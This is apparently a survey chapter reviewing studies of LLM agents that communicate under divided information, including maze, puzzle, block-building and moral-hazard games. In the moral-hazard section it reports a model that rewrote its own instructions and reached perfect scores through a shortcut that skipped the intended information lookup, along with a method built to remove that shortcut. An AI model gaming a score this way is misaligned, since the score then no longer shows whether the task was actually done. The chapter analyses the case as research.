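Models can benefit from a reply if the game makes it obvious what to ask. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) tested a problem much like the first two steps of pointer chasing. One agent has a table of yes-or-no entries and the other knows which entry they need. If the table holder can't see the question, it has to send one bit for every entry to be sure of including the right one. If the other agent asks first, a table of 64 entries requires six bits for the question and one for the reply.

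Chu and Shen used tables of 16 and 64 entries and limited the delivered messages to 64 tokens. With Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, two open-weight models released in 2026, asking first gave the right answer in all 100 games. The one-way method, in which a program sent as many labelled entries as would fit, gave the right answer in 74. When both agents could see the question from the start, both methods gave the right answer every time, which confirms that asking first helped by letting the table holder know what to send.

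The advantage of asking first disappeared when Chu and Shen changed how the table was written. A compact code with four entries per character fitted all 64 entries and the question into at most 33 tokens. Both the one-way method and asking first then got all 50 sampled games right. A game's interactivity level can therefore fall when someone finds a shorter way to write the same information.

With 1,024 entries, the coded table took about 240 tokens, or roughly four entries per token. At that rate, Alice's 10,240-bit table from the pointer chase would take about 2,400 tokens, which is well within what current models can read. But models don't always read a dense code accurately. Given all 1,024 entries, Qwen3.5-27B answered 22 of 25 questions correctly with a limit of 4,096 tokens for private reasoning, and all 25 when Chu and Shen raised the limit to 32,768. Asking first also gave 25 correct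 answers with only 28 tokens of messages, but it took three model calls instead of one. It processed about eight times as many tokens overall as the one-way method with the lower reasoning limit, so a short conversation can take more computation than a long message.

Some models did not always ask the question. Gemma 4 E4B, a small model from Google, left it out in 32 of 50 games and got 35 right, compared with 37 for the one-way method. In the 16 games where both the question and the correct entry reached the answering agent, the answer was always right. Qwen3.5-9B usually asked, but it left out the question more often when the token limit was higher, in one game out of 100 at 64 tokens and six at 1,024. Across these games and a similar set in which agents could also add comments, the 9B model gave 18 wrong answers. The question was missing in all 18, and the model was completely certain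 of its answer in 17 of them.

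## What dividing the information costs

In Chu and Shen's table games, the two agents always had the answer between them, but some pairs still lost because one agent never passed on the question. To measure how much dividing the information lowers a pair's score, researchers give the same task to a single agent that sees everything. If that agent succeeds and the pair fails, the task itself was not too hard. The difference in scores can also reflect other effects of adding a partner, not just the divided information.

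### One maze, two half-maps

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 language models on six-by-six mazes. They made two copies of each maze and hid about half the cells in each, so that the copies together showed the whole maze. Each model attempted mazes in three conditions: alone with the full map, alone with both half-maps, and in self-play, where each player had one half-map. The second condition shows whether a model can combine two half-maps. Any further drop in performance in the third comes from having to combine them through conversation.

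Players in a pair had to agree on every move and could make only one move at a time, for up to 50 turns. They could describe the maze however they liked. Another language model then read the conversation and extracted the route. The main score is the share of the shortest route that the players completed. If the shortest route has eight steps and they stop two steps from the goal, they score $(8-2)/8 = 0.75$.

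With the full map, about half the models solved nearly every maze. About a third did significantly worse with two half-maps, and almost all did worse with a partner than alone.

| Model playing with a copy of itself | Average score | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 | 1% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.38 | 5% |

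Dividing the information barely reduced GPT-5's performance. Its few recorded failures were correct routes written in a notation that the grading program did not recognise, and it did nearly as well on ten-by-ten mazes. Newer models have since overtaken it, so the best ones probably no longer have difficulty with mazes this small.

Some of the gap may come from the test itself. A model working alone submitted a complete route and could review it, while a pair had to commit to one move at a time. Pairs of Claude Sonnet 4 agents sometimes explored separately, which the rules did not forbid but the grading program counted as failure. Conversations were also harder to grade than solo answers. When Davidson and colleagues brought in two other models as graders, at least one verdict differed for 29% of the successful pairs, against 9% of the successful solo runs, though average scores barely changed.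 The length of the conversations is a less likely explanation, because most ended within 20 to 40 short messages.

Many pairs failed because they never agreed on how to describe the maze. In one game between two copies of Grok 3, a model from xAI, one player wrote coordinates as row then column and the other read them as column then row. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same in either order, so they did not reveal the mismatch. The models of pragmatic inference described earlier assume that both players give words the same literal meaning, but even these two copies of the same model did not.

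o3 usually avoided this problem. In one opening message, it set out a coordinate system, gave its starting position and asked for the cells it was missing. GPT-4.1 mini explained what the map symbols meant but proposed no coordinates. Across 53 pairings of models, those that did more to align their maps scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69. Stronger models do more of this and are also better at mazes, so the correlation alone is weak evidence. A second experiment is more convincing. o3 wrote only the first message of a conversation, and then a copy of GPT-4.1 mini took its place. The two small models did much better than they did without that message, although o3 had seen only half the maze when it wrote it. Bringing o3 in later helped less, especially after the small models had been talking for a while.

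The order of speaking matters. Together, o3 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when it spoke second. When o3 spoke second, it partly adopted its partner's style and planned a few steps at a time instead of mapping the maze. Two weak models can also do worse together than with copies of themselves. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.39 with a copy of itself and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.36, but the two scored 0.28 together when GPT-4.1 mini spoke first.

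### What the second agent adds

A partner can also catch mistakes, so the performance gap between one agent and a team reflects both the loss from dividing the information and the gain from having a partner. Separating the two requires another condition, in which several agents talk and all of them see all the information. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes this condition in part of a benchmark of 180 joint decisions.

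In their task-allocation problems, a leader and two workers divide up ten tasks. Each knows its own resources, such as time, and part of what the team shares, such as a budget. They talk for up to six rounds and the leader decides. The score is the percentage of the best possible reward, and a plan that exceeds any limit scores zero. Let $A$ be the score of one agent with all the information, $B$ the score of a team with divided information, and $C$ the score of a team in which everyone sees everything. Then

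$$A - B = (C - B) - (C - A)$$

The first bracket is the cost of dividing the information and the second is the benefit of discussing the decision.

| Model | One agent, sees all ($A$) | Team, divided ($B$) | Team, all see all ($C$) | Cost of dividing | Benefit of discussing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 91.7 | 80.3 | 95.5 | 15.3 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 53.5 | 87.8 | 34.3 | 8.0 |
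| GLM-4.7 | 58.5 | 60.1 | 79.5 | 19.4 | 21.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40.5 | 49.7 | 55.0 | 5.3 | 14.5 |

Dividing the information lowered GLM-4.7's score by 19 points, but discussion raised it by slightly more, so the team scored slightly higher than the single agent. Comparing only those two scores would therefore hide the harm from dividing the information. In one failed solo run, the agent worked out that a third task would bring a worker to seven hours when only six were available, but assigned it anyway. In the team, each agent checked the proposal against its own limits and objected.

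The benefit may come from repeated review of the plan rather than from discussion itself. The single agent decided in one round, while the team had up to six, and Wang and colleagues switched off the models' private reasoning. A single agent that reviewed its plan six times might have caught the same errors.

The benchmark also has two kinds of menu-planning problem, in which two agents choose dishes from limited ingredients. Each sees about half the ingredients. In the numerical version, each also knows how one guest rates every dish. GPT-5.1 scored 96.7 alone and 95.6 as a pair, while GPT-4.1 mini fell from 94.6 to 12.1. In the other version, each agent gets an incomplete written description of both guests, and GPT-5.1 fell from 90.7 to 56.0.

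Much of that last drop comes from the scoring rule. Only 60% of the pair's menus were feasible, and the rest scored zero even if most of their dishes were possible. Under a rule that gives partial credit, GPT-5.1's pairs scored 79.9 and the gap shrank from 35 points to 11. Agents also often thought they had more of an ingredient than they did. This error was associated with larger gaps, but it explained only about 4% of the variation in this version and 8% in the numerical one.

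### When one message can hold everything

*AsymPuzl* (Cadet, Koh and Chin, 2025) uses a simpler game in which the division of information is almost the only difficulty. The solution is a row of coloured shapes. Alice knows only the order of the shapes, and Bob knows only the colour of each one. On every turn, each agent can send a message and change its own working version of the row.

Two turns are enough to solve a puzzle. On the first, Alice sends the order of the shapes, and Bob rearranges his row and replies with the colours. On the second, Alice fills in the colours. GPT-5 and a Claude 4 model usually played this way, and they solved all 30 five-piece puzzles and every 20-piece puzzle.

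| Model (five pieces) | Alone, full information | Pair, no feedback | Pair, told who has finished | Pair, told every wrong position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 100% | 53.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 43.3% | 80.0% | 56.7% |
| Claude 3.5 | 100% | 66.7% | 83.3% | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
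| Llama 3.2 11B | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo solved every puzzle alone and none as a pair. Its messages averaged about eight tokens, hardly enough to list five shapes, and it often left its row unchanged when the puzzle was still unsolved. Llama 3.2 made too many changes, altering each position more than four times on average when once is enough. In one game, both Llama players repeated their previous messages. GPT-4o sometimes lost track of what its partner could see. In one case, GPT-4o playing as Alice asked Bob to confirm that a colour matched her own row, which he couldn't see.

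Cadet and colleagues suggest that the most detailed feedback overloaded the agents. It told Alice which positions in Bob's row were wrong, although she could not see his row. The evidence is clear only for Claude 3.5, whose score fell from 83.3% to 36.7%. With only 30 puzzles, GPT-4o's drop could be due to chance, and gpt-oss-120B improved slightly. Simpler feedback about an agent's own row helped all three.

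Full disclosure makes the game easy because it leaves each player with a single-agent problem, as in Pynadath and Tambe's result about free messages, and nearly every model can solve this puzzle alone. There is also little information to share. Five shapes can appear in $5! = 120$ orders, so Alice has to convey about 7 bits, and 20 shapes would take about 61. Half the map of a small maze also fits in one message, and the more successful maze players generally shared their halves early.

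If a message cannot hold everything, the sender has to choose what to include, and the right choice depends on what the partner lacks. The two-word limit in InfoJigsaw and the 256-token budget in the benchmark of five games both force this choice. AsymPuzl has no limit on messages, so GPT-5's perfect score there does not show how well it would choose under one.

### Offering information and asking for it

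*Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a game in which players can share their private information, but sharing it takes time. The game adapts Einstein puzzles, logic problems in which a few clues determine where everything goes. Two players sit across a table with four bins and must put four to six objects in the right ones. Each player can reach only two of the bins, so they pass some objects across the middle. The clues are rules such as "the bear and the car go in the same row", and each player gets some of them without knowing which ones the partner has. Moving an object, sharing a rule and asking about an object each take a turn, and the players aim to finish in as few turns as possible.

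Peng and colleagues compared four settings, in which players could both offer rules and ask for them, only offer, only ask, or do neither. Players who could only ask could still answer their partner's questions. The researchers further trained (fine-tuned) three small open-weight models on 1,000 games played by a planning program. They tested each model on 300 new games, with and without written reasoning before each move.

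They also added a verifier, a program that screens a player's moves. The model proposes four possible actions, and the verifier selects the first that is physically possible, does not repeat something already shared and fits the rules the player knows. It also combines rules, so if A is in the same row as B and B is in the same row as C, it infers that A is in the same row as C. The verifier needs no training, but somebody has to write the game's logic into it.

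| Llama 3.1 8B | With reasoning | With reasoning and verifier | Without reasoning | Without reasoning, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer and ask | 58.7% | 89.3% | 27.3% | 53.0% |
| Ask only | 56.7% | 82.7% | 33.7% | 52.0% |
| Offer only | 37.0% | 65.3% | 26.0% | 40.3% |
| Neither | 38.3% | 54.3% | 84.7% | 94.3% |

Players who could only ask did better than players who could only offer in 11 of 12 comparisons across the three models, with and without reasoning and the verifier. A player who offers a rule has to guess what the partner needs, whereas a partner who asks has already said what they need. Without the verifier, 79% of the rules that offer-only Llama players shared were redundant, compared with under 1% for ask-only players. Llama 3.1 with reasoning did best when it could do both, but the older Llama 3 did considerably better when it could only ask.

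Players with different abilities did worse than matched pairs in which both players could offer and ask. With reasoning and the verifier, an offer-only player and an ask-only player together solved 41% of games. The ask-only player could get rules by asking, but the offer-only player never asked, so it never received any.

In the bottom row of the table, Llama players that neither talked nor reasoned won 84.7% of games, more than any talking pair without the verifier. This makes it harder to claim that the game measures communication. Peng and colleagues attribute the result to memorised patterns of moves and repeated guessing. Guessing is easier because there are only four bins, and a rejected placement reveals part of what the partner could have said. The verifier raised success in this setting too, so much of its benefit comes from better reasoning about the rules, not from messages.

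Thirty participants played 360 games with these agents. They won 92.2% of games with the agent that could offer and ask and 91.1% with the silent one, in almost the same number of turns. But the silent agent had nearly twice as many placements rejected (3.6 per game against 1.9), and people found it more confusing. They tried to communicate with it about three times per game, although it never replied.

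### When finding out has a price

The players in these games start with all the information their partner needs. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), an agent first has to obtain that information. The study draws on economist Bengt Holmström's model of teams, in which a member may avoid an effort that would benefit everyone because the burden falls on that member alone.

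Two agents each choose from a list of options. An agent can see what each option is worth, but one option is unsafe, and only the agent's partner can find out which. To do so, the partner must pay 0.10 and give up the chance to answer an easy question worth 0.35. The partner can then post a warning. An agent that chooses the best safe option earns 0.15, and if both do, they split a team reward, which gives each 0.50.

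If both agents look up the fact and pass it on, each earns $0.15 + 0.50 - 0.10 = 0.55$. An agent that answers its own question while its partner helps earns $0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50$, so helping is slightly better. But if the partner won't help, looking up the fact loses points. An agent might decline to help because it expects that its partner won't help either.

| Model | Looked up the fact | Information transferred | Both chose correctly |
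|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0% | 88.9% | 77.8% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 59.0% | 52.7% | 27.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 51.1% | 51.1% | 22.2% |
| Fable 5 | 26.7% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.8% | 9.2% | 0% |
| Random valid actions | 55.8% | 6.1% | 11.7% |

Low scores have different causes. Gemma 2 2B usually paid for the fact but then failed to pass it on. Fable 5, from Anthropic, mostly answered its own question, but only about half its output was in the required format, which partly explains its score of zero.

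To isolate the effect of incentives, Malenfant replaced the partner with a program that always cooperated and varied two numbers: the price $k$ of looking up the fact and the agent's share $\alpha$ of the team reward. The agent's own gain from helping is then

$$\alpha - 0.35 - k$$

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed this formula closely. It never helped when its own gain from helping was slightly negative and always helped when that gain was slightly positive, even though helping was better for the team in both cases. Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the decisions where helping would lose it points, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3%. Both had correctly calculated that they would lose points, and in their written explanations they sometimes gave priority to keeping the partner from an unsafe choice. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the perfect team score, was therefore the model whose help depended most on gaining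 points for itself, and unwillingness to lose points cannot explain Fable 5's poor result in the full game.

Malenfant also let models rewrite their own instructions to raise the game score. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 went from 22.2% to 100% team success, but almost stopped looking anything up. Like the silent Llama players, the pair had found a way to win without communicating. In the original game, the unsafe option always had the highest visible value, and the new instructions were to take the second highest. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant made the unsafe option independent of the values, and to zero when the lowest-valued option was unsafe.

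The CREDIT method removes this shortcut during optimisation. It creates sets of games that look identical but have different unsafe options, then replays each game with and without the lookup. The lookup earns credit only if it improves the result in every version, after subtracting the penalty for using it. With instructions found this way, Muse Spark 1.1 looked up the fact, passed it on and succeeded every time in all three versions of the game. It did so even in the version where the unsafe option was the least attractive. An uninformed partner would usually have avoided that option anyway, and only 7.3% of the lookups led to a better result than not looking.

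## Which faults in a message do the damage

An agent that has looked up a fact can still communicate it badly. Its message might be false, irrelevant, incomplete or unclear, and each fault breaks one of the Gricean maxims. To find out which faults matter most, researchers at Colorado State University had language models build simulated Lego structures by following each other's instructions.

### Three Directors and a Builder

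*CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026) extends the two-player game to four players. The goal is to build a structure up to three layers high on a three-by-three grid, using blocks in five colours. Small blocks cover one square and large ones cover two. Three Directors each see one wall of the target structure. The Builder sees only the board and the Directors' messages, and can place or remove one block per turn.

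The three walls leave out two interior squares, which can hold up to two blocks each, so even the Directors together don't know the whole structure. A large block also looks small to a Director who can see only one end of it, so two Directors can describe the same block differently even though both report exactly what they see.

A Director has to consider what the Builder knows and also what the other two Directors are telling it. In their formal model, Nath and colleagues give the best combination of three messages as

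$$\pi(u_1, u_2, u_3) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{3} S_i(u_i)\,\exp\big(\lambda_i R_i(u_i)\big)$$

Here $S_i$ is how likely Director $i$ is to write the message given what it knows, $R_i$ is the progress the message brings, and $\lambda_i$ is a weight. Each $R_i$ depends on a single message, so an instruction earns the same reward even if another Director has just given it. The model therefore largely leaves out how speakers divide the work.

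In the experiment, 15 models took turns as the Directors, always with GPT-4o mini as the Builder. Each team had 20 turns to build each of 20 structures from an empty board. To avoid blaming the Directors for the Builder's poor spatial reasoning, Nath and colleagues also showed the Builder up to five correct next moves and asked it to pick the one that a Director seemed to be describing.

### Better messages, worse buildings

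GPT-4o mini also graded the Directors. It scored how accurately each Director reasoned in private about its own wall, and it separately scored the Director's public message, including whether it added something new, was specific, and focused on what only that Director could see. The last column below compares how often the Builder tried to remove a block with how often a removal was the right move.

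| Directors | Structure completed | Private reasoning (0–1) | Public message (0–1) | Excess removals (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.6% | 0.67 | 0.24 | 1.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.3% | 0.72 | 0.56 | −12.4 |
| GPT-4o | 63.3% | 0.79 | 0.71 | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 47.4% | 0.14 | 0.33 | −27.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.2% | 0.94 | 0.79 | 38.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.2% | 0.91 | 0.78 | 26.5 |
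| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.9% | 0.93 | 0.76 | 40.2 |

Across all 15 models, those whose messages scored higher tended to make less progress (a correlation of −0.60). Nath and colleagues attribute this to what they call correction spirals, in which Directors that study their own wall carefully notice more errors and ask for more removals, which use up turns. Excess removals account for 61% of the variation in progress between models. Adding the score for how much a Director focuses on what only it can see raises this to just 63%.

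In one spiral, with Qwen2.5-32B as the Directors, two Directors asked the Builder to remove a large orange block from the bottom layer, but the block was in the middle layer. On turns 10, 13 and 14, the Builder tried to remove the block underneath it, and the game rejected the move. On turn 14, the third Director endorsed the request even though it couldn't see the orange block. The Builder's list included a correct move throughout, but its instructions were to prioritize anything that two Directors agreed on.

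Mistakes about layers were the most common reason for failed moves in nearly every team. Some happened because the agents counted layers differently. When a Claude Sonnet 4.6 Director asked for a block on the "second level" of a stack that already held two blocks, the Builder took this to mean the middle layer. The two copies of Grok 3 in the maze experiment had a similar problem with coordinates.

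Teams with poor messages may also have done well because the Builder had a list of correct moves. A Builder that picks from the list at random will still make progress, so an empty or vague message does little harm. A specific but mistaken instruction does more harm because it draws the Builder away from the list. When Builders made correct moves, they often credited a Director whose message was empty, cut off, raw data or nearly a copy of another Director's. Such messages received 34% of the credit with DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 21% with Gemini 3 Flash. A control group with silent Directors would show how much of the progress came from the list alone.

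The Builder was supposed to ask for clarification if no listed move clearly matched, but it did so at most once per model in about 400 turns. By contrast, in a recording of four people playing with real blocks, the Builder and Directors exchanged 23 remarks in about 30 seconds before the Builder removed a single block. They spent much of that time on a block that looked green to one person and yellow to another.

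### What makes a message actionable

VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Flout at Your Own Risk*, use the same game to examine each maxim separately. They call a message fully actionable if it meets two conditions. Let $A$ be the set of claims the message makes, $K$ the claims that are true of the speaker's private state, and $B$ the claims already true of the board. First, everything in the message must be true, and at least some of it must be new:

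$$A \subseteq K \quad\text{and}\quad A \not\subseteq B$$

Second, the listener must be able to recover all of what the speaker still has to convey:

$$\frac{|A \cap K|}{|A \cup (K \setminus B)|} = 1$$

The set $K \setminus B$ contains what the speaker knows and the board does not yet show. In the full proof, it also excludes anything earlier messages have covered. A false message breaks the first half of the first condition, and an irrelevant one breaks the second half. VanderHoeven and colleagues assign the other two maxims to the ratio, which falls below 1 if a message contains too much, omits something or can be read in several ways.

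Suppose a Director's view contains a blue block at the bottom left, an orange block at the bottom right and a yellow block above the blue one. The blue block is already on the board. The Director says, "Put orange at the bottom right." The message's one claim is true, so the numerator is 1. The denominator counts that claim and the yellow block, which the Director hasn't mentioned, so the ratio is 1/2.

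| Claims in the message | First condition | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Orange | Met | 1/2 |
| Orange and yellow | Met | 2/2 |
| Blue, orange and yellow | Met | 3/3 |
| Blue | Not met: nothing new | 1/3 |
| Orange, yellow, and a red block that isn't there | Not met: one claim is false | 2/3 |
| Orange at the right, in either the bottom or the middle layer | Not met: one reading is false | 1/3 |

VanderHoeven and colleagues prove that a message that breaks any maxim fails at least one of the two conditions. They also argue that failing each condition has a different effect. False or irrelevant messages should lead to moves that the game rejects, whereas too much, too little or unclear information should lead to moves that are legal but wrong. A more capable listener should be able to make up for the second kind of fault but not the first.

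### How much the theorem proves

Most of the theorem follows directly from the definitions. In the proof, being truthful means $A \subseteq K$, which is the first half of the first condition. Being relevant means that some claim is not in $B$, which is the second half. Saying neither too much nor too little means that $A$ contains everything that remains to be said and nothing outside $K$, which is exactly what a ratio of 1 requires. The proof confirms that the definitions fit together, but it can't show that Grice's maxims, as people ordinarily understand them, are necessary for cooperation.

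The second condition also makes the first one redundant. A ratio of 1 requires every claim to be true and nothing to be missing, so if anything remained to be said, the message must contain something new. The two conditions don't separate the maxims cleanly either. The ambiguous message in the table fails the truth condition because the definition counts every possible reading as a claim. If both readings were true, the message could pass both conditions despite being unclear, so the proof doesn't fully cover clarity.

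The definition of saying too much is also unusual. It counts only claims about things outside the speaker's view, which already break the truth condition. The third message in the table therefore gets a perfect ratio, even though it repeats that the bottom left is blue, which everyone can see.

The standard for a fully actionable message is too strict for ordinary instructions, and most sensible messages don't meet it. "Put orange at the bottom right" is true, new and easy to follow, but it scores only 1/2 because it doesn't describe the rest of the wall. The Builder can place only one block per turn, and the Directors were instructed to focus on one or a few steps.

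The prediction about rejected moves needs further assumptions. The game rejects moves that are physically impossible, such as placing a block in mid-air. If a Director asks for a red block where the goal has a blue one, the Builder can usually comply, and the move is legal but wrong. The experiments therefore need to test whether false messages lead mainly to rejected moves.

### What separate views cost

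In these experiments, most games began with part of the structure already built, such as the first layer or one Director's wall. The main measure is how much of the structure the team added in 20 turns, in percentage points. The results below are from games with no special instructions about how to interpret messages.

| Players | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| One Builder that sees all three walls | 62.4 | 63.5 |
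| Team in which everyone sees all three walls | 10.1 | 16.1 |
| Team with separate views | 5.8 | 6.5 |

The single Builder completed 92–93% of the structure, while the teams with pooled views completed 40–46%. VanderHoeven and colleagues take the single Builder's result as evidence that the task itself is not too hard. But at each step the program also gave the single Builder, and not the teams, a list of three legal moves worked out from the goal. This list could reveal interior blocks that none of the three views show. The drop from 92% to 40% therefore combines the effects of adding Directors and removing the list.

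CRAFT gives some idea of how much the list matters when Directors are talking. Its teams, which had the list, completed 35% of the structure with GPT-4.1 mini as the Directors and an empty board at the start. Similar teams without the list completed 28% in the games that VanderHoeven and colleagues used to collect training data. The comparison is rough because the Builders were different models, but a list of correct moves clearly doesn't guarantee 92% when the Builder also has messages to consider. A single Builder without the list would be a fairer baseline.

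Comparing the two kinds of team avoids this problem. For GPT-4.1 mini, separating the views lowered progress by 4.3 points, which is less than the standard error of the difference (about 4.9, if the two sets of games are treated as independent). For GPT-5.4 mini, progress dropped by 9.6 points, with a standard error of about 3.6. Dividing the information probably hurt GPT-5.4 mini, but most of the difficulty was present even when everyone could see everything.

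The starting position also had a large effect that the averages don't show. In the training games, teams gained 28 points when they started from an empty board but lost 4.9 when the first two layers were already correct. In the second case they were removing correct blocks, much like the teams in a correction spiral.

### Asking the Builder to read between the lines

The teams in this table also had a tool that was switched off in CRAFT. Before choosing a move, the Builder could use it to test how much progress each Director's instruction would bring. VanderHoeven and colleagues describe the tool as an approximation of a pragmatic listener in the RSA sense. But it calculates progress from the hidden goal, which no listener could know. This in effect gives the Builder part of the answer, which weakens the separation of information that the experiment is meant to test.

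They then compared two additions to the Builder's instructions. One told a literal Builder to take each message at face value. The other told a pragmatic Builder to consider which Director was most informative and whether anything was misleading, off-task or unclear. GPT-4.1 mini was the Builder in every case, and each figure is the gain averaged over 40 games.

| Builder's instructions | GPT-4.1 mini Directors, with tool | Same, without tool | GPT-5.4 mini Directors, with tool | Same, without tool |
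|---|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 5.8 | 1.4 | 7.9 | 5.4 |
| Literal | 6.4 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Pragmatic | 8.7 | −0.1 | 8.4 | 4.7 |

When GPT-4.1 mini played the Directors, pragmatic instructions and the tool raised the gain from 5.8 to 8.7 points ($p \approx 0.05$). They made no significant difference when GPT-5.4 mini played the Directors ($p \approx 0.74$). VanderHoeven and colleagues conclude that the newer model already writes messages a literal reader can follow, as RSA would predict of a good speaker.

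The evidence that pragmatic instructions help is weak. Only one of the table's eight comparisons with the unmodified instructions reached the 0.05 threshold. If the additions had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be about a one-in-three chance of at least one such result. Without the tool, the same pragmatic instructions lowered the score slightly. The benefit also depended on the wording. VanderHoeven and colleagues tried two other versions of each instruction on six structures, with the tool. The pragmatic Builder scored higher in one version (6.8 points to 4.5), and the literal Builder scored higher in the other (9.3 to 4.8).

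The case for better speakers is somewhat stronger. When the Builder had no tool and no added instructions, using GPT-5.4 mini instead of GPT-4.1 mini for the Directors raised the gain from 1.4 to 5.4 points. With the tool, the difference was about half as large, perhaps because the Builder could use the tool to discard bad instructions.

### One maxim at a time

VanderHoeven and colleagues analysed games with five sets of Directors: GPT-5.4 mini, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B, and three further-trained versions of Qwen. They ranked falsehood as the most harmful fault, followed by irrelevance, the wrong amount of information and lack of clarity.

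To measure truthfulness, GPT-4.1 mini judged whether each message gave the right colour, size and layer for a block. Moves were slightly better when more of these details were correct, with a correlation of 0.06 when GPT-4.1 mini was the Builder and 0.07 when GPT-5.4 mini was. These correlations were statistically significant ($p < 0.001$) because the sample was large. Getting the size right seemed to matter most, possibly because a correctly placed large block fills two squares.

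Irrelevance had a more visible effect. Sometimes a Director kept giving instructions after its own wall was complete. When GPT-4.1 mini followed such an instruction, its move succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 73% when it followed a different Director. For GPT-5.4 mini, the figures were 65% and 82%. But an instruction to change a wall that is already correct is false as well as irrelevant, so the test can't separate the two faults.

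VanderHoeven and colleagues measured the amount of information by message length, scaled so that each model's shortest message was 0 and its longest was 1. They report that excess length made messages harder to use, with $p \approx 0.007$ for the GPT-4.1 mini Builder. But the overall correlation between length and failed moves was −0.074, so longer messages went with slightly fewer failed moves. A correlation of that size would give a p-value of about 0.007 for a sample of this size. Length had almost no correlation with how correct the moves were.

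Length is a poor measure of this maxim. A short message might omit a necessary detail or say all it needs to, and a long one might be repetitive or just complete. The scaling is also a problem. In games with the GPT-4.1 mini Builder, GPT-5.4 mini's messages had 13 to 41 words and the untrained Qwen model's had 65 to 601, so GPT-5.4 mini's "longest" message was shorter than Qwen's "shortest". Counting the necessary claims a message omits and the unnecessary ones it adds would be closer to what Grice meant.

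The test of clarity looked at turns in which a Director gave two instructions at once. This made practically no difference, and success rates were at least 98% either way. However, two instructions can both be perfectly clear, and the comparison included only removals, nearly all of which succeeded, so it had little chance of detecting any harm.

The ranking is based on statistical significance, which depends on sample size as well as effect size. Judged by effect size, irrelevance could well be worse than falsehood. The experiments support the broader claim that wrong or pointless instructions do harm, but they don't show that missing or unclear information does less harm.

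The prediction about better listeners has more support. VanderHoeven and colleagues scored every move from 0 to 6, with the lowest scores for rejected moves and requests for clarification. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-5.4 mini as the Builder cut the share of moves in the lowest range from 23% to 9%, but barely changed the share in the highest range, from 24.7% to 25.8%. The stronger Builder could make a legal move from a poor instruction, but it was hardly any better at finding the right move.

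### Training Directors to write usable messages

VanderHoeven and colleagues also tried to improve the speakers by preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse examples. They collected 6,201 pairs from 200 games between GPT-4.1 mini agents. Each pair contained the message the Builder acted on and another Director's message from the same turn. They trained small open-weight models in three ways: imitating the preferred messages; direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred message more likely relative to the rejected one; and IPO, a variant of DPO that keeps the model closer to its starting point.

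Two judges checked a sample of messages from ten games for accuracy.

| Qwen3.5-9B Directors | Correct details, GPT-4.1 mini as judge | Correct details, GPT-5.4 mini as judge | Correct layer, GPT-4.1 mini as judge | Correct layer, GPT-5.4 mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 56.5% | 54.0% | 33.9% | 22.7% |
| Imitation | 84.6% | 76.8% | 74.2% | 47.4% |
| DPO | 88.0% | 75.1% | 74.6% | 42.9% |
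| IPO | 95.5% | 78.9% | 89.6% | 48.9% |

Both judges rated the trained Directors far more accurate, but the teams did not reliably build more. Imitation often reduced progress slightly. DPO recovered some of the loss with a GPT-4.1 mini Builder, although VanderHoeven and colleagues call its gains fragile. With a GPT-5.4 mini Builder, most differences were within the margin of error. One Llama model trained with IPO kept asking the Builder to place and remove the same few blocks.

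The way VanderHoeven and colleagues chose the message pairs may explain part of this. The preferred message was the one the Builder followed, even when that message was incorrect. The two Directors also saw different walls, so a message might have been preferred because its wall needed more work, not because of its wording. The Directors may have learned to sound like GPT-4.1 mini giving a plausible instruction. VanderHoeven and colleagues suggest that imitation produced messages that sounded actionable but no longer reflected the board.

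The judges were least dependable about layers, which were also the main cause of failed moves. One judge found the IPO Directors right about layers 90% of the time, and the other 49%. The more generous judge was the same model that had written the training messages. In CRAFT, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o agreed only 47% of the time on whether a Director had identified the right layer. Running the same judge twice gave nearly identical scores, which shows that the judge was consistent but not that it was accurate.

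The CRAFT judge that assessed the Directors' messages as a group gave much higher scores on turns when the Builder made a correct move. Nath and colleagues present this as evidence that the group's messages matter more than any individual's. But the judge also saw the list of correct moves and the Builder's explanation of its choice, so it had clues about the outcome before it graded the messages.

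*How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* found that a model that writes poor messages may still judge them well, though in one of its tasks the judge's instructions pointed out the false assumption to look for. The block game would allow a stricter check, in which a model could translate each message into claims about colour, size and position, and a program could compare those claims with the Director's actual view.

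## Training agents on the shared score alone

VanderHoeven and colleagues trained their Directors on messages that the Builder had followed, even if following them led to a wrong move. A more direct method is reinforcement learning from whole games of self-play. It needs only the score, not examples of good messages or a judge. But a single score at the end of a game gives little information about which messages helped.

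### One score for every message

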